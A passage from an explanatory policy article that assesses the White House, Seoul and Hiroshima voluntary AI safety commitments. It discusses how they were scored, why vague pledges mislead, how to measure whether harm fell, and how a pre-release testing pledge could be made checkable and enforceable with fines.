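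| Have testers attack models to find dangers | 35% |
| Help solve society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The lowest average, 17 per cent for protecting model weights, may be too high. Wang and colleagues give Palantir full marks in their detailed results but none in the summary that reports this average. No other company scored above 67 per cent, and at least ten scored zero.

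Wang and colleagues could measure only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights well. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. A confidential inspection would be a better test of security.

The highest average, for labelling images and audio, is also misleading because companies that make neither got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

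These scores are two years old and do not cover today's models. The Trump administration withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but still has no penalties.

### The Seoul and Hiroshima promises

Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

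METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

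It is easy to check whether companies have published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Their promise to stop if risks become intolerable is much harder to check, because each company decides which risks are intolerable and whether its own model has reached them. California has since turned part of the Seoul promise into law. The largest frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, but they still write the framework themselves.

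The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct has 11 commitments. Companies did not formally sign it, unlike the White House and Seoul promises. The OECD runs a reporting system in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. Common questions make the answers easier to compare, but the OECD publishes them without checking whether they are true, so even a full set of answers shows only that a company took part, not that it kept the commitments.

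### Why a good score can mislead

Companies tend to grade themselves generously. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but did not say that its reward scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public reports on its models as sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic has a more useful page that matches each of its promises to what it has done. Outsiders can use it to look for gaps, though Anthropic chose the evidence.

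Companies can hardly break a promise that is vague enough. Those that signed the White House commitments promised to work on "protecting children", without a definition or a target. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, because the text offered no basis for a stricter standard. Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

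Exceptions can have the same effect. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Read literally, it would never apply to a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

Companies may also have already been doing most of what they promised when they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, or similar companies that refused, so the results cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

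### Measuring whether harm fell

No study of the White House, Seoul or Hiroshima AI commitments has shown that they reduced harm. Counting incidents is not enough to tell whether they did, because AI use is growing quickly. If serious incidents rise from 10 to 15 a year while use triples, the number of incidents per unit of use halves. But the public still suffers five more incidents a year, so a government needs to know both the total and the rate.

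A government could learn little about the worst dangers even from a perfect count. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the annual chance is 5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is about 60 per cent. A government could therefore go ten years without a catastrophe and still not know which risk it faced.

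Frequent events, such as near misses, can provide evidence sooner than rare ones, as can measuring how many hours skilled testers need to defeat a model's safeguards. If testers needed two hours last year and need 40 this year, the safeguards have probably improved, provided the testers were equally skilled both times.

Quantum computing has a similar problem, because a spy who decrypts stolen messages will keep quiet about it. Governments can more easily count how many of their important systems use post-quantum encryption, and this count is a good substitute as long as the encryption isn't broken.

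### Rewriting a vague pledge

A typical promise is "We will test our models before release." A company could keep it by having one employee ask a model ten questions on the morning of launch. An outsider could check the version below, though its thresholds and deadlines are invented.

| What the pledge must settle | Checkable commitment |
|---|---|
| Which models | Every model that beats the company's previous best on a public list of tests, including models that only its employees use |
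| Who tests | An evaluator whom a public agency chooses and pays, using a fee on developers |
| What they test | Skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, attempts to escape control and the ability to automate AI research, with and without safeguards and with a published pass mark for each |
| By when | The evaluator gets access at least 30 days before the company releases the model or uses it to develop the next one, and reports within 21 days |
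| Who sees the result | The company and the national AI security institute see the full report; the public sees the dates, methods and verdict, without details that would help an attacker |
| What follows failure | The company may not release the model or use it in development until it passes a new test, and pays a fine if it does so anyway |

The pass mark also has to specify the number of attempts, because a dangerous model will often pass if the evaluator gives it only one.

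The deadlines make some violations easy to see. If the evaluator gets access on 1 March and reports on 22 March that the model has failed, the company has to fix it and have it tested again. If the model goes on sale on 2 April and nobody has published a second verdict, the company has broken its promise.

The agency should also record what the company did before it signed. A company that now gives evaluators 30 days has changed its behaviour only if it used to give them fewer, such as five. If no model ever fails a test, the agency should check whether the tests are too easy.

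A government would need a law to impose the fine or stop a release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would go further. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The fine should depend on how easily the agency can detect a violation. Suppose a company gains $200 million by skipping the 30 days. Everyone can see an early release, so a fine slightly above $200 million would remove the gain. Secret use inside the company is much harder to detect. If inspectors had a 25 per cent chance of discovering it, the fine would have to exceed $800 million.
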